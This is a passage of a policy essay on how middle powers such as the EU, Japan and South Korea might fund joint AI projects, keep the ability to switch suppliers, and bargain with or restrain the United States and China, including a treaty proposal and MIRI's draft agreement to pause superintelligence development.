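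Middle powers are further behind on funding. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI and robotics would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The total is about $35 billion, at most 5 per cent of the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026.

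Europe could borrow more, but new common debt would face political and legal obstacles, including the need for unanimity on changes to the EU's budget and revenue. Brookings therefore sees more promise in public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. If they committed 1 per cent of that to a joint project's products, the project would have €20 billion a year in sales, twice the public funding on offer for the data centres. Developers could borrow against these contracts before they had a product to sell. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, with exceptions for security.

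Japan already has a project that other middle powers could join. Noetra, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each chip had the computing power of ten H100s, the cluster would have less than half the compute that SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five frontier developers, was using at the end of 2025. Relying on Nvidia's chips would also expose the project to American export controls.

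A joint general-purpose model would also have to compete with Chinese models that are close to the frontier and that middle powers can already download. To be worth its cost, it would have to beat the free models available at its release, which is still some way off. Noetra plans a model that handles several kinds of data for around the 2028 fiscal year and one for robots around 2030, while the first of the EU's new data centres should open in about mid-2028. Brookings recommends competing where buyers care who operates a system and under whose laws, such as in hospitals, power grids and ports. For example, a regulator might reject a Chinese control system for a power station at any price. This is a better market for a latecomer than general chatbots, but systems built for it would not replace access to the best American models for research or cyber defence.

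### Who would control the shared machines?

Europe has tried joint industrial projects before. Airbus became a world-class aircraft maker because one company had capital, responsibility for delivery and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European data and cloud network, never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. It had an association that worked on standards, but little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product.

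Brookings proposes that members of a joint AI project receive access in return for what they contribute, and that major decisions on sharing resources require a supermajority. No single member could then dominate or block the project. But without a veto, a member also can't stop the others from voting against its interests, as in the earlier vote over the data centre. If Europe, Japan and South Korea each started with computing time worth 40 and any two could decide how to divide it, those two could take the third's share.

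The members could prevent this by fixing each one's share in a contract that a vote cannot change. They could also ensure that any two members who took the third's share would lose purchasing contracts worth more than 40 in total, so they would gain nothing. Brookings recommends long-term purchasing commitments partly for this purpose.

South Korea shows why the distribution would be contentious. According to its science ministry, the country produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States and 35 in China. It also makes many of the memory chips that AI systems need. With so much to offer, it would probably want more than an equal share. Japan and South Korea also still distrust each other over technology transfers. Brookings suggests starting with a few governments and companies around Noetra and admitting others later. This would make agreement easier, though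 the founders might be reluctant to give newcomers much influence.

### Keeping the option to switch

A country can also improve its position without its own model. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, describes sovereign AI strategies as those that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. A hospital system that can run on any of three models gives a government some of this control, even if all three are foreign.

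Brookings calls its version modular sovereignty. Middle powers would keep their data and software portable, hold stocks of chips, maintain open-weight models as a reserve, and share the capabilities that need scale. They would still work within Pax Silica on matters such as supply chains. The plan does not depend on threatening to join China, since a country that can change one supplier at a time has less need to switch blocs.

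The cost of switching models affects the price a country pays even if it never switches. In the earlier example, a government gains 100 a year from a closed model and could use an open one worth 70, so it pays the closed model's owner 15. If changing its systems would cost 40 a year, the open model is worth only 30 and the government pays 35. If better standards cut that cost to 10, it pays 20. The standards therefore save it 15 a year, provided that it could start using the open model during the negotiations.

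The United States may try to punish even this limited independence. Brookings expects that Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose trade measures on semiconductors, or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. A country that relies on American military protection may fear these threats more than losing access to a model. Portable software also does not solve a chip shortage, because open and closed models may need the same Nvidia machines.

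Middle powers have some leverage because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply memory chips, lithography machines (which print circuits on chips) and other equipment and materials that American companies need. Brookings argues that they should not use these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues (2026) are more open to applying pressure, and consider leverage at such chokepoints valuable in almost every technological future.

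The two positions are closer than they look. A customer can know what it would lose from a break without the supplier making any threat. But the customer has to believe that a break could happen, so a public promise never to withhold the machines would weaken the position that Brookings wants to preserve. Actually withholding them would give the United States a strong reason to develop its own substitutes. Middle powers probably do best to keep the option of withholding the machines and say little about it.

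### Restraining both superpowers

The strategies so far are meant for a world where the race continues. If superintelligence might kill everyone or give one country permanent control, even good access to the winner's models would be a poor result. A coalition of middle powers could instead try to penalize racing enough to deter both superpowers.

One proposed treaty would begin without the United States or China. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. A country that pursued dangerous research would face tighter export controls, then sanctions, and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat and claim a right of self-defence. They would agree in advance on what would trigger these responses and act together, so that no single member faced all the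 retaliation.

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. States could therefore sign early without provoking a superpower while the members were still weak. The EU and India together would probably meet both conditions. As more countries joined, outsiders would lose more trade, and each superpower might eventually prefer joining to facing a coalition that included the other.

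The strongest objection is that the United States could pick off the members one by one. Suppose five states have signed, each would lose 30 if America raced, and America would gain 50 by racing. It can pay members to leave:

| Members the treaty needs to work | States America has to win over | What it has to pay in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Just over 30 |
| 4 | 2 | Just over 60 |
| 3 | 3 | Just over 90 |

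If the treaty needs every member, America can profit by paying one of them to leave and then racing. If the coalition has one member to spare, America would have to pay two, which would cost more than it would gain from racing. A coalition should therefore recruit more states than it needs.

In practice, America might pay much less. The table assumes that each state demands the full 30 it would lose. But a state might leave for a small reward if it expects the others to hold firm, since its own departure would then seem harmless, or if it expects them to give in, since refusing would then seem pointless. America could also threaten to withdraw chips or military protection, which might cost it less than any payment. Joint retaliation would help only if the members trusted one another to carry it out. The EU and India have also both signed up to an American-led coalition that offers them more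 immediate benefits.

Sanctions may also be least effective when the danger is greatest, because a superpower that believes it is close to a decisive advantage may accept a few years of isolation to get it. Acting on the claimed right of self-defence could lead to the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts with the superpowers instead. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its draft agreement would stop the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades, until developers could make superintelligence safe.

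The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

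An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Scher and colleagues expect it might later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. They defend the small council because it reflects who has power over AI today and because the agreement can adapt more quickly if fewer parties have to consent to a change.

The second argument has some force. Suppose every council member has a veto and is equally likely to vote yes or no. A proposal then passes a quarter of the time with two members, an eighth of the time with three, and about one time in a thousand with ten. Real governments do not vote at random, but a large council of states with vetoes might well fail to respond to a new danger.

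A state without a seat on the small council, however, cannot change any decision, so its power index is zero, as Luxembourg's was under the old voting rules. It would still benefit from a lower risk of disaster and could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues also suggest rewarding participation with security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions where rewards are not enough.

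Outsiders have some bargaining power before they sign, because the superpowers will eventually need them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The agreement also depends on the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, because it requires tracking every new AI chip. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could reasonably ask for seats on the council in exchange for their cooperation. A country with neither advanced developers nor a place in the supply chain could offer much less, and the threat of sanctions would weaken its position further.

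The limits would affect countries unequally. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow. The United States and China would already have many models of that size, but a country that had never trained one could not do so under the agreement. But the leaders would lose the chance to pull further ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Middle powers that mainly fear being left behind might therefore gain more from the freeze than they would lose.

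Even so, they would be trusting two governments not to rewrite the rules at their expense. A limited veto could reduce this risk without slowing the council's other work. For example, the council might need a member state's consent before cutting off that state's access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

### What the superpowers have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI without including other countries, but they are far from an agreement like MIRI's. In September 2026 they agreed to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

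On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. These measures could make everyone safer, but they do not limit how fast either country develops AI.

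The presidents met on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account was less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

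On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Middle powers therefore do not face the United States and China jointly controlling who may develop AI. But they also cannot count on the superpowers to restrain themselves, and they are not part of the talks that might eventually change this.

### Which strategy suits which future?

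Winter-Levy and his colleagues argue that the right choice depends on two things nobody can yet predict, which are how fast the best AI improves and how large the "frontier premium" is. The frontier premium is their name for how much better the leading systems are than models anyone can get free or cheaply. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four possible worlds.

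In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group uses huge amounts of compute to develop systems that others cannot easily copy. Developers learn to stop competitors from training cheaper models on their outputs, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap with China grows rapidly. Washington then has the means and a strong reason to restrict the best models, as it briefly did in June 2026. For some middle powers, the best strategy may be to control something in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

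The bargaining examples from earlier sections suggest where the other strategies fit. The following assignments are inferences from those examples, not Carnegie's recommendations:

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | A joint model for specialised uses has time to succeed, and switching is cheap | A joint effort has time to narrow the gap, if its members can pay for it |
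| Fast progress | Portable systems let a country adopt each new open model | A joint model arrives too late, so access depends on what a country can offer or withhold |

The premium matters so much because it determines a country's outside option. If open models are far behind closed ones, portable software only makes it easier to move to a much worse model. Aligning with a patron is then more attractive because the patron has more to offer, but the patron can also keep its allies with fewer concessions.

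Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Progress has been fast, but open-weight models have stayed close enough to the frontier to suggest that the premium on frontier access is fairly small for most uses. They are further behind in cybersecurity, where the United States restricted access. A country can therefore have a strong bargaining position over office software but a weak one over the tools that protect its power grid.

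The table has no separate cell for restraint. Restraint is most valuable when progress is fast, because there is less time to make AI safe, but a large premium also gives the leader more to lose by stopping. A coalition for restraint has a better chance if it forms before either superpower believes it is about to win.

Governments that wait to see which scenario unfolds may lose useful options. Winter-Levy and his colleagues point out that Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone needed its chips for AI. A country that started building a comparable position today might not finish before the most important decisions about access are made. A country that already makes something essential, as South Korea does with memory chips, can use it to bargain now.
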